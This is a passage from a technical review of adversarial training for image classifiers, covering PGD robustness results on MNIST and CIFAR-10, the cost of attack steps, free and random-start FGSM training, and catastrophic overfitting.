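The experiment covers only ten images, and 100,000 starting points are a very sparse sample of a space with thousands of dimensions. CIFAR-10 images have 3,072 values, so a box with sides 99% as long as those of the allowed range contains only 0.99³⁰⁷², or about 4 × 10⁻¹⁴, of the range's volume. A much higher peak could lie inside such a box, and all 100,000 random starts would almost certainly fall outside it. PGD could then enter the box only if the gradient happened to lead there.

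### The first-order conjecture

A first-order attack uses only the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. From the experiment with restarts, Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no first-order attack will find much higher local maxima than PGD does. If so, a network that withstands PGD should also withstand every other first-order attack. They compared the idea to modern cryptography, which aims to protect only against attackers with limited computing time. They considered the restriction to first-order attacks reasonable because researchers solve nearly all large optimisation problems in machine learning with first-order methods.

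In some of their own tests, they replaced cross-entropy with a loss by Carlini and Wagner, which directly compares the network's score for the correct class with its scores for wrong ones. On MNIST, accuracy was 94.0% after 40 steps with this loss and 93.2% with ordinary PGD. On CIFAR-10, it was 46.8% after 30 steps with this loss and 45.8% after 20 steps of ordinary PGD.

Mądry and colleagues also invited others to break their networks. *mnist challenge* (2017) is a public ranking of attacks on a network whose weights they released that October. PGD with 100 steps and 50 random starts lowered the network's accuracy to 89.62%. The best attack in the ranking, submitted almost four years later, lowered it to 88.00%. In *cifar10 challenge* (2017), 20-step PGD with 10 random starts lowered accuracy to 45.21%, and the best attack listed by August 2018 lowered it to 44.71%. On both networks, PGD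 with restarts came within two percentage points of the strongest listed attacks, some of which may not have been first-order.

Mądry and colleagues acknowledged that isolated peaks with a much higher loss might exist. They conjectured only that first-order attacks would struggle to find them, so an attack that does not rely on gradients might succeed. Robustness at one ε also does not guarantee robustness at a larger ε or to other kinds of change, such as rotation.

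Gradient masking is a more serious gap, because it can defeat PGD and other first-order attacks. The conjecture would then hold for a network that is still vulnerable.

### Results on MNIST

The MNIST network has two convolutional layers, with 32 and 64 filters, followed by a layer of 1,024 units. After ordinary training, it correctly classified 99.2% of clean test images but only 6.4% of those perturbed with FGSM at ε = 0.3. The table shows its accuracy after training with 40-step PGD at the same ε.

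| Attack | Random starts | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 98.8% |
| FGSM | – | 95.6% |
| PGD, 40 steps | 1 | 93.2% |
| PGD, 100 steps | 1 | 91.8% |
| PGD, 40 steps | 20 | 90.4% |
| PGD, 100 steps | 20 | 89.3% |

Adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by only 0.4 percentage points. Restarts lowered robust accuracy more than extra steps did, although they also took more computation. Restarts can matter even though all starting points lead to similar losses, because a small difference in loss is enough to change the network's prediction when an image is close to the boundary between two classes.

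An ε of 0.3 is very large for an image, about 76 on the 255-point scale. At anything above 0.5, an attacker could turn every digit into the same uniform grey, so no classifier could do better than guessing. The network can tolerate changes of 0.3 partly because MNIST digits are almost entirely black and white. Mądry and colleagues inspected its weights and found that it used only 3 of the 32 filters in its first layer, each with a single nonzero weight. Such a filter works as a brightness threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, for example, a black pixel that an attacker brightens from 0 to 0.3 still produces an output of zero.

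Mądry and colleagues tried to build these features into a network by hand, without adversarial training, but PGD fooled the resulting networks on every test image. The adversarially trained network's accuracy dropped sharply once the attacker could change pixels by slightly more than 0.3, the ε used in training, whereas accuracy on CIFAR-10 declined smoothly. CIFAR-10's photographs contain many intermediate pixel values, so a simple threshold offers them much less protection.

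The thresholds probably also caused gradient masking, because an output that stays at zero has a gradient of zero. Mądry and colleagues tested the MNIST network against perturbations limited by Euclidean length instead. PGD rarely fooled it even at a length of 4.5, which is enough to confuse a person, and they first described this as significant resistance. In a later revision of the paper, they added an attack that uses the network's decisions but no gradients. With it, they found that the network was much more vulnerable than it had appeared under PGD, although still more robust than a normally trained one.

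### Results on CIFAR-10

For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used a residual network (in which connections skip over some of the layers) and a version of it with layers ten times as wide. They trained both networks in three ways at ε = 8/255. The table shows accuracy on all 10,000 test images.

| Network | Training | Clean | FGSM | PGD, 7 steps | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | standard | 92.7% | 27.5% | 1.2% | 0.8% |
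| Simple | FGSM | 87.4% | 90.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Simple | PGD, 7 steps | 79.4% | 51.7% | 47.1% | 43.7% |
| Wide | standard | 95.2% | 32.7% | 4.1% | 3.5% |
| Wide | FGSM | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Wide | PGD, 7 steps | 87.3% | 56.1% | 50.0% | 45.8% |

Both networks trained on FGSM show label leaking, and neither has any robustness to PGD. Mądry and colleagues noted that FGSM can be a reasonable attack to train against when ε is small, because the loss is then often close enough to linear that FGSM and PGD find similar perturbations.

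PGD training raised the wide network's accuracy under the 20-step attack from 3.5% to 45.8%. It lowered clean accuracy by 7.9 percentage points for the wide network and 13.3 points for the simple one. Mądry and colleagues called the robustness significant but "still far from satisfactory". The wide network's accuracy was 4.2 points lower under the 20-step attack than under the 7-step attack used in training, so seven steps do not find every harmful perturbation.

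The network was more robust to attackers without access to its weights. Its accuracy was 64.2% on PGD images made using a separate copy of the network also trained with PGD, and 86.0%, barely below clean accuracy, on images made using a normally trained copy. Kannan and colleagues later also found that networks trained on multi-step attacks are better sources of transferred attacks.

### Network capacity

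A network needs more capacity to classify images robustly than to classify them accurately. A robust classifier's boundary must pass between the two classes of images and also stay outside the box of allowed perturbations around every image. A straight line may be enough to separate the images when staying outside the boxes requires a line with many bends.

Mądry and colleagues tested this on MNIST, starting with a tiny network and repeatedly doubling its size. The smallest had 2 filters in its first layer, 4 in its second and 64 units in its final hidden layer. Small networks trained against PGD at ε = 0.3 learned to give the same answer for every image, although the same networks could learn to classify digits accurately with ordinary training.

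*A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* (2021), a theoretical paper on how many parameters a robust network needs, reads from the 2017 plot that robust accuracy jumped from about 10% to about 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached about 95% at around 3 million. With ten classes, always giving the same answer achieves about 10%.

Collapse to a single class depends on ε as well as capacity. Liu, Salzmann and colleagues (2020), in *On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training*, proved that when ε is large enough, the best linear classifier gives every input the same answer. Suppose that a feature is +1 for one class and −1 for the other, and ε is 1.2. The attacker can flip the sign of each value, so any nonzero weight on the feature increases the worst-case loss, and the best weight is zero. The proof does not extend to deep networks, but in Liu and colleagues' experiments, deep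 networks trained with a larger ε took longer to improve on their random starting weights, and some ended up as constant classifiers.

Liu and colleagues also showed why a large ε makes training less stable. A tiny change in the weights can make the worst perturbation jump from one part of the range to another, which makes the gradient for the weights jump too. The largest possible gradient jump grows in proportion to ε. In the earlier example with loss wδ, the worst perturbation jumps from −1 to 1 as w crosses zero. To make training more stable, they started with a small ε and increased it gradually, then varied it in cycles. This improved robust accuracy and made the results less sensitive to the learning rate, the size of each weight update, without adding computation.

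On CIFAR-10, widening the network improved robustness much more on training images than on test images. Mądry and colleagues report a final training loss under PGD of 1.11 for the simple network and 0.0218 for the wide one, which correspond to typical probabilities of about 33% and 98% for the correct class. The wide network had therefore fit its training images almost perfectly against 7-step PGD. But under the 20-step attack on test images, it was only 2.1 percentage points more accurate than the simple network. The extra width improved clean test accuracy by much more, from 79.4% to 87.3%.

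Larger networks are also slightly more robust without any adversarial training. After standard training on CIFAR-10, the wide network was 32.7% accurate under FGSM, compared with 27.5% for the simple one. Borji (2022), in *Overparametrization improves robustness against adversarial attacks*, looked for the same effect in 26 small networks on three datasets. He found that his main measure, the average of clean and robust accuracy, rose with the number of parameters, up to a point. Some of this increase only reflects better clean accuracy, but a weaker relationship remained when he corrected for that.

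The capacity experiments only partly support Kurakin and colleagues' suspicion that their network was too small for multi-step training on ImageNet. The MNIST results confirm that a network can be too small to learn anything from PGD examples. But those networks predicted the same class for every input, while Kurakin and colleagues reported a milder failure, with lower clean accuracy and no gain in robustness. On CIFAR-10, even the simple network, which was a tenth the width of the wide network, became robust.

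Mądry and colleagues pointed out that their result contradicted the one on ImageNet, but did not test why. Unlike Kurakin and colleagues, they trained only on adversarial images, started each attack at a random point and kept ε fixed, at half the maximum used in the earlier work. CIFAR-10 also has only 10 classes, while ImageNet has 1,000. Liu and colleagues' results suggest that the smaller ε made training easier. Xie and Yuille's later experiments on ImageNet give more direct evidence that removing clean images from the batch helped.

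## How many steps: what each adds and what it costs

Mądry and colleagues trained with 7 attack steps on CIFAR-10 and 40 on MNIST. Extra steps bring the attack closer to the worst perturbation, but each one slows training. In later experiments on CIFAR-10, most of the gain in robustness came within about ten steps, as long as the steps were large enough for the attack to reach the edge of the allowed range.

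### The cost of a step

For each weight update, ordinary training makes one forward pass, which computes the network's output and the loss, and one backward pass, which computes the gradient. An attack step also needs one of each. Training with K attack steps therefore takes K pairs of passes for the attack and one more for the weights:

cost compared with ordinary training ≈ K + 1.

By this count, 7-step training costs 8 times as much as ordinary training, 10-step training 11 times and 40-step training 41 times.

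The actual compute can be lower, because an attack step needs fewer gradients than a weight update. In each layer, ordinary backpropagation computes one gradient for the layer's weights and another for its inputs, which it passes to the layer before. An attack needs only the gradient for the inputs. If each gradient takes about as long to compute as a forward pass, an attack step takes two units of work and a weight update takes three, a ratio of 0.67. *TAET* (2025), a study of adversarial training on unbalanced datasets, gives a ratio of about 0.62. At that ratio, training with K attack steps takes 1 + 0.62K times as much compute as ordinary training, or about 5.3 times for 7 steps and 7.2 times for 10. A training program gets this reduction only if it skips the weight gradients during the attack.

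Measured training time rises linearly with the number of attack steps, as the formula predicts, but less steeply. In *TAET*, one pass through the training set took 54 seconds with 5 attack steps, 85 with 10, 208 with 30 and 270 with 40. That is about 23 seconds plus about 6.2 seconds per step. Training with 40 steps took 3.2 times as long as training with 10, less than the 3.7 times expected if time were proportional to K + 1.

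More hardware speeds up training only up to a point, because a program can split a batch across many processors but has to run the attack steps one after another, each starting where the last one ended. In *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*, Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2020) ran 10-step training on 32 cores of Google's specialised chips. They made 78,000 weight updates, which took about 860,000 pairs of forward and backward passes, in an hour and a half. The computing time that multi-step training needs is the main reason researchers later returned to one-step training.

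### Training steps and test steps

Researchers run test attacks on the finished network, so they can use far more steps than in training, and they often need to. *Proper Network Interpretability Helps Adversarial Robustness in Classification* (2020) tested networks with PGD attacks of 1, 10, 100 and 200 steps. An adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network had accuracies of 59.0%, 20.5%, 18.5% and 18.5% respectively, so its accuracy had levelled off by 100 steps.

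A short test can mislead. In the same comparison, an MNIST network trained with an alternative method called IG-Norm was 90.5% accurate under a 10-step attack, close to the 94.5% of an adversarially trained network. Under 100 steps, the adversarially trained network was still 89.0% accurate, but the IG-Norm network's accuracy fell to 0.5%.

*Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) recorded the step at which each correctly classified input first failed during a 20-step test at ε = 0.1. With ordinary training, failures were concentrated at the first step, but with adversarial training at the same ε they were spread across the attack. A shorter test would therefore have counted some vulnerable inputs as robust. A network trained at ε = 0.2 still classified many inputs correctly after all 20 steps.

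To compare networks trained with different numbers of steps, one has to test them all with the same strong attack. Since 2020, the usual choice has been AutoAttack, a fixed set of attacks.

### Varying the number of training steps

Gowal and colleagues trained 28-layer wide residual networks on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, using between 1 and 16 attack steps. They tested all the networks with two attacks from AutoAttack, each with 100 steps and 5 random starts, and a third attack with 200 steps and 10 starts. They also repeated the training with 500,000 extra images labelled by another network. The table gives step sizes and distances in units of 1/255.

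| Training steps (K) | Step size (α) | K × α | Passes per update (K + 1) | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Robust accuracy with extra images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 2 | 70.3% | 33.5% | 41.8% |
| 2 | 5 | 10 | 3 | 87.8% | 47.8% | 53.9% |
| 4 | 2.5 | 10 | 5 | 88.0% | 47.9% | 55.5% |
| 8 | 1.8 | 14 | 9 | 86.3% | 50.1% | 57.9% |
| 10 | 1.8 | 18 | 11 | 84.9% | 50.8% | 58.4% |
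| 16 | 1.8 | 29 | 17 | 85.9% | 51.3% | 58.9% |

Going from 2 steps to 16 raised robust accuracy by 3.6 percentage points and took almost six times as many passes. Most of this gain came between 4 and 10 steps. Going from 10 steps to 16 added 0.5 points and took 55% more passes.

That last gain is close to the variation between training runs. Gowal and colleagues trained the 10-step network ten times, and its robust accuracy varied by about 0.23 points. For every other row, they trained two networks and reported the one that did better on held-out images. The gain from 10 to 16 steps was almost the same when they trained with the extra images, which makes it more likely to be real, but they did not consider it significant and used 10 steps in the rest of their work.

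Robust accuracy can be raised by half a point with less compute than extra steps require. Keeping 10 steps but raising the training ε from 8/255 to 9.6/255 increased robust accuracy at 8/255 to 51.8%, with no extra passes. Adding data helped much more. With the extra images, even 2-step training gave higher robust accuracy than 16-step training without them.

Clean accuracy was about two points lower with 16 steps than with 2. The exact difference is hard to judge because clean accuracy varied by 1.2 points between runs of the same 10-step training.

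The one-step network did much worse than the others on both measures. For each run, Gowal and colleagues kept the weights that gave the highest accuracy under 40-step PGD on held-out images. One-step training often collapses partway through, so the weights they kept probably came from early in the run, before the network had learned to classify well.

For the networks in the table trained with 1, 2 and 4 steps, the training attacks could change a pixel value by at most 10 in total, but from 8 steps on this limit grew too. The improvement between 4 and 10 steps therefore reflects both a finer search and larger permitted changes. Between 2 and 4 steps, where the limit was constant, robust accuracy rose by only 0.2 points, or 1.6 with the extra images.

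On ImageNet, the benefit of extra steps depends on the rest of the training procedure. When Xie and Yuille reduced the training attack from 30 steps to 20, accuracy against a 2,000-step attack fell by 1.0 point for the network trained only on adversarial images and by 7.3 points for the one trained on mixed batches. Their 5-step training on adversarial images alone, described earlier, lost only 3.3 points compared with 30-step training and used about a fifth of the passes.

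The effect of adding steps also depends on the size of the test perturbations. *Fast Training of Deep Neural Networks Robust to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) compared 1-step and 7-step training with a limit on the Euclidean length of the perturbation, testing with 20-step PGD and 10 random starts. One-step training gave higher accuracy against small perturbations but lower accuracy against large ones. Training against a weak attack can thus have much the same effect as training with a smaller ε.

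### Step size and reach

K steps of size α can move a pixel value by at most Kα. If Kα is less than ε, an attack that starts at the clean image cannot reach the edge of the allowed range, so the network trains only against perturbations of at most Kα. A random start can put the far edge of the range almost 2ε away.

*TAET*, for example, varied the number of training steps for a ResNet-18 on a version of CIFAR-10 in which the most common class has ten times as many images as the rarest. Training used a custom loss, ε = 8/255, and attacks that started almost exactly at the clean images. The step size appears to have been 1/255, because the 10-step results are identical to those the paper lists elsewhere for that size.

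| Training steps | K × α (out of 255) | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy | Seconds per pass through the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 78.9% | 19.8% | 54 |
| 10 | 10 | 74.3% | 31.2% | 85 |
| 20 | 20 | 73.3% | 31.4% | not given |
| 30 | 30 | 73.2% | 33.2% | 208 |
| 40 | 40 | 73.9% | 32.2% | 270 |

Going from 5 to 10 steps raised robust accuracy by 11.4 points, far more than any gain between 2 and 16 steps in Gowal and colleagues' experiment. The likely reason is that five steps of 1/255 cover only 5/255, so the network was never trained on the larger perturbations that AutoAttack uses. Ten steps are enough to reach the limit on perturbation size, and increasing the number to 30 added only 2 points.

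*Rethinking PGD Attack* (2023) reports a similar jump on ordinary CIFAR-10. Training with 10 steps instead of 5 raised robust accuracy by 9 to 15 points on three networks and lowered clean accuracy by 5 to 9 points. The paper tested robustness only with a 10-step PGD attack, so the absolute robust accuracies are probably too high. Gowal and colleagues used a larger step size when they took fewer steps, and saw a much smaller difference between 4 and 10 steps.

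The same mistake can make a test attack weaker than FGSM. Rajhans and Khawarev (2026), in *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, attacked a small neural network that detects malicious network traffic. Its inputs are lists of measurements, each rescaled to have a standard deviation of 1. They had found in earlier work that 10-step PGD did less damage than FGSM, even though it used ten times as many gradients. To find out why, they varied the step size and averaged the network's accuracy over ten values of ε from 0 to 0.30. A lower average means a stronger attack.

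| Test attack | Step size | K × α | Values of ε it cannot reach | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | ε | ε | 0 of 10 | 71.3% |
| PGD, 10 steps | 0.005 | 0.05 | 8 of 10 | 77.6% |
| PGD, 10 steps | 0.01 | 0.10 | 6 of 10 | 76.1% |
| PGD, 10 steps | 0.02 | 0.20 | 3 of 10 | 72.4% |
| PGD, 10 steps | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0 of 10 | 67.9% |
| PGD, 10 steps | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0 of 10 | 67.4% |

PGD overtook FGSM at a step size somewhere between 0.02 and 0.05. Ten steps can cover the largest ε only if each is at least 0.03, so the total distance PGD can move explains the result well.

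Rajhans and Khawarev instead argue that clipping stops the attack from reaching the edge when ε is small, and that the problem is specific to rescaled tabular data. But clipping acts only on values that have already reached the edge. They also treat ten steps of 0.01 as adding up to 0.30, when the total is 0.10. The number of steps times the step size limits attacks on images too, as the 5-step result in *TAET* shows.

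They recommend Dong and colleagues' rule, α = ε/K. Under this rule the K steps add up to exactly ε, so an attack that takes a step in the wrong direction can't reach the full ε. Gowal and colleagues used a larger step of 1.25ε/K to allow for such errors, with a minimum step size of 0.007 on a scale from 0 to 1. This minimum let their longer attacks travel further.

A step can also be too large. In *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2019) trained an 8-layer network on CIFAR-10 with 20 attack steps and varied the step size from ε/8 to ε. Steps of ε/2 or ε/4 gave the most robust networks. A step of ε moves a pixel value halfway across the allowed range, so it can easily jump over a peak in the loss. At ε/8, the 20 steps add up to 2.5ε, which is enough to cross the 2ε range in a straight line but leaves little room for changes of direction.

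Wang and colleagues then fixed the step size at ε/6 and varied the number of training steps from 10 to 40. Robustness barely changed. Twelve steps of this size can cross the whole range from any starting point, and additional steps barely strengthened the attack.

### Measuring how far an attack has converged

To compare attacks with different settings, Wang and colleagues needed a measure of how close each had come to a maximum. The loss is a poor guide because its highest possible value differs from image to image. They proposed a measure called the First-Order Stationary Condition, or FOSC. It is the largest further increase in loss that the linear approximation predicts for any move from the current point to another point in the allowed range:

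c(xₖ) = max over allowed x of (x − xₖ) · g = ε‖g‖₁ − (xₖ − x₀) · g.

Here x₀ is the clean image, xₖ is the attack's current point, g is the gradient there, and ‖g‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of its entries. The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. FOSC is never negative. It is zero if the gradient is zero, or if every pixel value is already at the edge of its allowed range in the direction of its gradient.

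In the one-pixel example from the first section, the gain is 4δ − 0.5δ² and ε is 8. FOSC is 32 at the clean image, 12 after one IFGSM step of size 2, and 0 at the peak. At δ = 8, where FGSM ends, FOSC is 64 because the slope is −4 and the opposite edge is 16 away.

Wang and colleagues sorted the adversarial versions of CIFAR-10 test images into 20 groups by FOSC. The network was less accurate on groups with lower FOSC. When they trained networks with different step sizes, the final distributions of FOSC differed in line with the networks' robustness, while the distributions of the loss were almost the same.

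A low FOSC value does not prove that an attack has found the worst perturbation, because FOSC is also zero at a lower local maximum of the loss and wherever gradient masking has made the loss flat.

### Weaker attacks early in training

The training attack has so far kept the same settings throughout training, but there are reasons to make it weaker at first. An untrained network has not yet learned where the boundaries between classes should be, and a strong attack can push many images far across them. The network then has to fit heavily distorted images before it can classify clean ones. Liu and colleagues found that training with a large ε is slow to get started, which points to the same difficulty.

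In 2018, Cai and colleagues proposed curriculum adversarial training, which gradually strengthens the attack. Wang and colleagues examined why this might help using FOSC, which is lower when an attack has converged better. They trained a network for 120 epochs with a 10-step PGD attack and found that the attack's examples had much lower FOSC values at epoch 10 than at epochs 60 and 100. PGD could therefore find well-converged examples easily early in training, and Wang and colleagues suspected that the network was overfitting to them.

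To test this, they used FGSM for the first 20 epochs and 10-step PGD for the rest. The final network was more robust than one trained with PGD throughout. The later PGD attacks also converged better, with the share of examples whose FOSC was below 0.1 rising from under 30% to over 35%. By the K + 1 count, this schedule also needs about 14% fewer passes.

They turned this into a schedule that sets a target for FOSC at each epoch t:

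cₜ = max(c_max − t · c_max/T′, 0).

The starting value c_max is roughly the average FOSC of FGSM examples, and T′ is an epoch shortly before the end of training. After every attack step, the program computes each image's FOSC and stops perturbing the image if the value is at or below the target. Most images need only a few steps early in training, but the attack uses more of the K steps as the target falls to zero. Wang and colleagues also proved that training with this schedule converges under certain assumptions, using approximate maxima instead of the exact ones that Danskin's theorem requires. Their experiments predate AutoAttack, so they measured the gains in robustness with weaker tests.

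*TAET* trains without attacks for the first 40 of 100 epochs. Compared with adversarial training from the start, this raised clean accuracy by 7.2 points and AutoAttack accuracy by 1.0 point. Based on the paper's estimate of 0.62 for the relative computation of an attack step, it also reduces computation by about 34%. The paper gives 39% because it counts ordinary and adversarial epochs in different units.

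Other evidence suggests that starting with a weak attack makes little difference to the final network. Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training*, trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with 10-step PGD and raised ε from zero to 8/255 over the first 10, 15 or 20 epochs. AutoAttack accuracy was between 48.2% and 48.5%, compared with 48.5% when ε was constant. Liu and colleagues had reported an improvement from a gradual increase, but they then varied ε in cycles. Starting with a weak attack is therefore a fairly safe way to save computation, but it doesn't reliably improve robustness.

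### Stopping the attack early

Another approach varies the number of steps from image to image. *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger* (2020) proposes PGD-K-τ, which takes at most K steps and stops τ steps after the network first misclassifies the image. With τ = 0, the attack stops just across the boundary between classes, and with τ = K it is ordinary PGD. When τ is small, images that are easy to attack receive small perturbations, while the most resistant ones still go through all K steps. The runner-up in the defence track of a 2018 competition had already used the idea.

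In experiments with a small convolutional network and a ResNet-18, clean accuracy kept falling as τ increased beyond 2, but robust accuracy had levelled off. This suggests that the later steps of ordinary PGD lower clean accuracy without improving robust accuracy.

A stronger test does not support that conclusion. Pang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 with early-stopped attacks, raising τ by one twice during training, and tried three schedules for these increases. Clean accuracy rose from 82.5% to between 85.7% and 86.6%, while accuracy under 10-step PGD fell by less than one point. But accuracy under AutoAttack, the stronger test, fell by 1.9 to 2.5 points, from 48.5% to between 46.0% and 46.6%.

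Simply using fewer steps gives a similar trade-off. In Gowal and colleagues' experiment, cutting the attack steps used in training from 10 to 2 raised clean accuracy by 3.0 points and lowered robust accuracy by 3.1, with about a quarter of the passes.

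## 2019 to 2026: the return of one-step training and its sudden failures

In 2019, training a CIFAR-10 network against 7-step PGD took about four days on one graphics card. Shafahi, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Training for Free!*, reduced this to 13 hours by reusing the gradients from the weight updates for the attack. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, then trained a smaller network in minutes with a single FGSM step from a random starting point. But a network can lose all its robustness within one epoch of one-step training, and much of the later research is about explaining and preventing this.

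### Free training

In a weight update, backpropagation works back from the loss to the network's first layer. Continuing to the pixels costs very little and gives the gradient that an attack needs. Shafahi and colleagues therefore used one backward pass for both purposes. Each pass gives only one attack step, so they trained on every batch m times in a row:

1. Take a new batch x, but keep the perturbation δ from the previous batch.
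2. Compute the loss on x + δ and, in one backward pass, its gradients with respect to the weights and the pixels.
3. Update the weights to lower the loss.
4. Add ε times the sign of the pixel gradient to δ, and clip δ to the range from −ε to ε.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the network has trained on the batch m times.

Dividing the number of epochs by m keeps the total number of passes the same as in ordinary training. With m = 8, a 200-epoch run is cut to 25 epochs. The weights also change between attack steps, so each perturbation is one update out of date.

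The table shows results for a wide residual network on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255. The test attack was 20-step PGD with 10 random starts.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.0% | 0.0% | 780 |
| Free, m = 2 | 91.5% | 33.4% | 816 |
| Free, m = 4 | 87.8% | 40.7% | 800 |
| Free, m = 8 | 86.0% | 46.3% | 785 |
| Free, m = 10 | 83.9% | 45.9% | 785 |
| PGD, 7 steps | 87.3% | 45.5% | 5,418 |

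With m = 8, free training matched the robustness of 7-step training in about a seventh of the time. *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) repeated the method on a similar network and got nearly the same result, 85.9% clean and 46.1% robust accuracy. Larger values of m lower clean accuracy, partly because repeating batches lowers it even without an attack.

Free training did less well on ImageNet. Shafahi and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 at ε = 4/255 on a workstation with four P100 graphics cards. Free training with m = 4 took 50 hours and gave 60.2% clean accuracy and 31.8% accuracy under 100-step PGD. Training with 2-step PGD took 174 hours but gave 64.1% and 36.3%. Still, 50 hours on four cards put robust ImageNet training within reach of small research groups, whereas earlier multi-step training had used clusters of 53 and 128 cards.

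### FGSM with a random start

Free training takes FGSM-sized steps, yet its networks withstand PGD, while networks trained on ordinary FGSM do not. Wong and colleagues noticed that free training starts each attack from the previous batch's perturbation instead of the clean image. That perturbation belongs to different photographs, so they suspected that any nonzero start would work as well. They drew a random η for each image, with entries between −ε and ε, and took one step:

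δ = Clip(η + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x + η, y))), with α = 1.25ε.

A step of ε from a random point often stops short of the edge of the allowed range, so the method uses a slightly larger step. It needs twice as many passes through the network as ordinary training.

They also borrowed two techniques from DAWNBench, a competition in fast training: a learning rate that rises and then falls once over the run, and 16-bit arithmetic for part of the computation. The table shows results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, trained with these techniques on one GeForce RTX 2080 Ti. The test attack was 50-step PGD with 10 random starts.

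| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM from the clean image | 85.2% | 0.0% | 12.4 |
| FGSM from the previous batch's perturbation | 86.0% | 42.4% | 12.2 |
| FGSM from a random start, α = ε | 85.3% | 44.0% | 12.3 |
| FGSM from a random start, α = 1.25ε | 83.8% | 46.1% | 12.2 |
| FGSM from a random start, α = 2ε | 86.1% | 0.0% | 12.1 |
| Free, m = 8 | 78.4% | 46.2% | 20.9 |
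| PGD, 7 steps | 82.5% | 50.7% | 68.8 |

Wong and colleagues concluded that FGSM training with a random start is as effective as PGD training. Its accuracy under attack matched the 45.8% that Mądry and colleagues had published, but that earlier result came from a different network and a weaker test. In the like-for-like comparison, 7-step PGD training was 4.6 percentage points more robust.

Most of the time saved came from the smaller network and the DAWNBench techniques rather than from the one-step attack. On the same card, the original 7-step code took 4,966 minutes. With those two changes, 7-step training reached 45% robust accuracy in 17.5 minutes, about 280 times faster. Replacing the seven attack steps with one reduced the time to 6.3 minutes, a further factor of 2.8.

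On ImageNet at ε = 2/255, the one-step method reached 43.4% robust accuracy and 60.9% clean accuracy in 12 hours on four of these cards. Free training reached 43.3% robust accuracy and 64.4% clean accuracy in 52 hours.

Gradient masking had made earlier one-step networks look robust when they were not, so Wong and colleagues also checked small MNIST networks with an exact verifier. The networks were robust at ε = 0.1, with certified accuracy of 96.8% after one-step training and 96.7% after PGD training.

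Tramèr and colleagues had earlier tried training with a random step before FGSM, but it failed. Their random step and gradient step were each ε/2 long, so every pixel value changed by either 0 or ε. Wong and colleagues trained ten MNIST networks this way at ε = 0.3. Robust accuracy averaged 34.6%, with a standard deviation of 36 points, because some runs worked and others failed completely. Drawing the starting point uniformly from the whole range raised the average to 72.9%. Also lengthening the gradient step to ε raised it to 86.2% and reduced the standard deviation to 0.75 points.

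### Catastrophic overfitting

The two rows with 0.0% robust accuracy in the ResNet-18 table show what Wong and colleagues named catastrophic overfitting. The network becomes moderately robust during one-step training, then suddenly loses all accuracy under multi-step attacks while its accuracy under the one-step attack stays high or rises.

In *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020) trained a ResNet-18 with ordinary FGSM at ε = 8/255 and recorded a collapse on CIFAR-10 test images around epoch 23 of 30.

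| Measure | Before the collapse | After the collapse |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under PGD | 40.1% | 0.0% |
| Accuracy under FGSM | 43.5% | 86.7% |
| Gradient alignment | 0.95 | 0.05 |

Gradient alignment is the average cosine similarity between the loss gradient at the clean image and the gradient at a random point within the allowed range. It is 1 if the gradient has the same direction throughout the range, and close to 0 if the two gradients are unrelated. Until the collapse, the average loss under PGD was never more than 5% higher than under FGSM, so a single FGSM step was finding nearly the worst perturbation.

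The training loss does not reveal the collapse, because the network becomes better at classifying the FGSM images it trains on. Robust accuracy also falls to zero on the training images, which distinguishes the collapse from robust overfitting, a slow decline that affects only test images. Wong and colleagues detected the collapse by running a 5-step PGD attack on one training batch after every epoch. Stopping training when they detected it preserved some robustness, but the network had not finished learning. With ordinary FGSM, it reached 38.9% robust accuracy and only 71.1% clean accuracy.

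The risk of sudden failure grows with ε. In Andriushchenko and Flammarion's experiments on CIFAR-10, ordinary FGSM worked up to ε = 6/255. With a random start, it worked up to 9/255, but robust accuracy was zero at 10/255. The limit also depends on the network. In *Make Some Noise* (2022), de Jorge, Bibi and colleagues found that ordinary FGSM still gave 44.0% robust accuracy at 8/255 on VGG-16, an older design without skip connections, but collapsed at 10/255.

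### How the loss becomes curved

FGSM moves the image to a corner of the box of allowed perturbations. After the collapse, the loss curves sharply between the clean image and that corner, with low values at both ends and high values in between.

The one-pixel example from the first section, with a gain of 4δ − 0.5δ², has this shape. Training on the loss at δ = 8, where FGSM lands, does not lower the peak at δ = 4. Wong and colleagues saw the same pattern in a collapsed CIFAR-10 network. Its PGD perturbations tended to end inside the range, whereas those for a robust network were mostly near the edge.

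One-step training works at first because a new network is close to linear over such short distances. Andriushchenko and Flammarion's ResNet-18 had a gradient alignment of 0.85 before training. They also proved that alignment is at least 0.5 in a very wide one-layer convolutional network with random weights.

To see how the curvature develops, researchers trained a network with one convolutional layer and four filters at ε = 10/255. It collapsed around epoch 6. One filter had turned into an edge detector, which strongly amplifies small differences between neighbouring pixels, and its weights kept growing. A little noise was enough to switch many of its ReLU units on or off, and each switch changes the gradient. Setting this filter to zero raised gradient alignment from 0.08 to 0.71. The researchers could not find any such filter in deep networks.

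Researchers disagree about why a random start helps. Wong and colleagues thought it gave the network more varied perturbations, including some from inside the allowed range. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by training with 10-step PGD but moving every final perturbation to a corner of that range. Robust accuracy was 50.6%, compared with 50.5% for ordinary PGD, so training on interior points was unnecessary.

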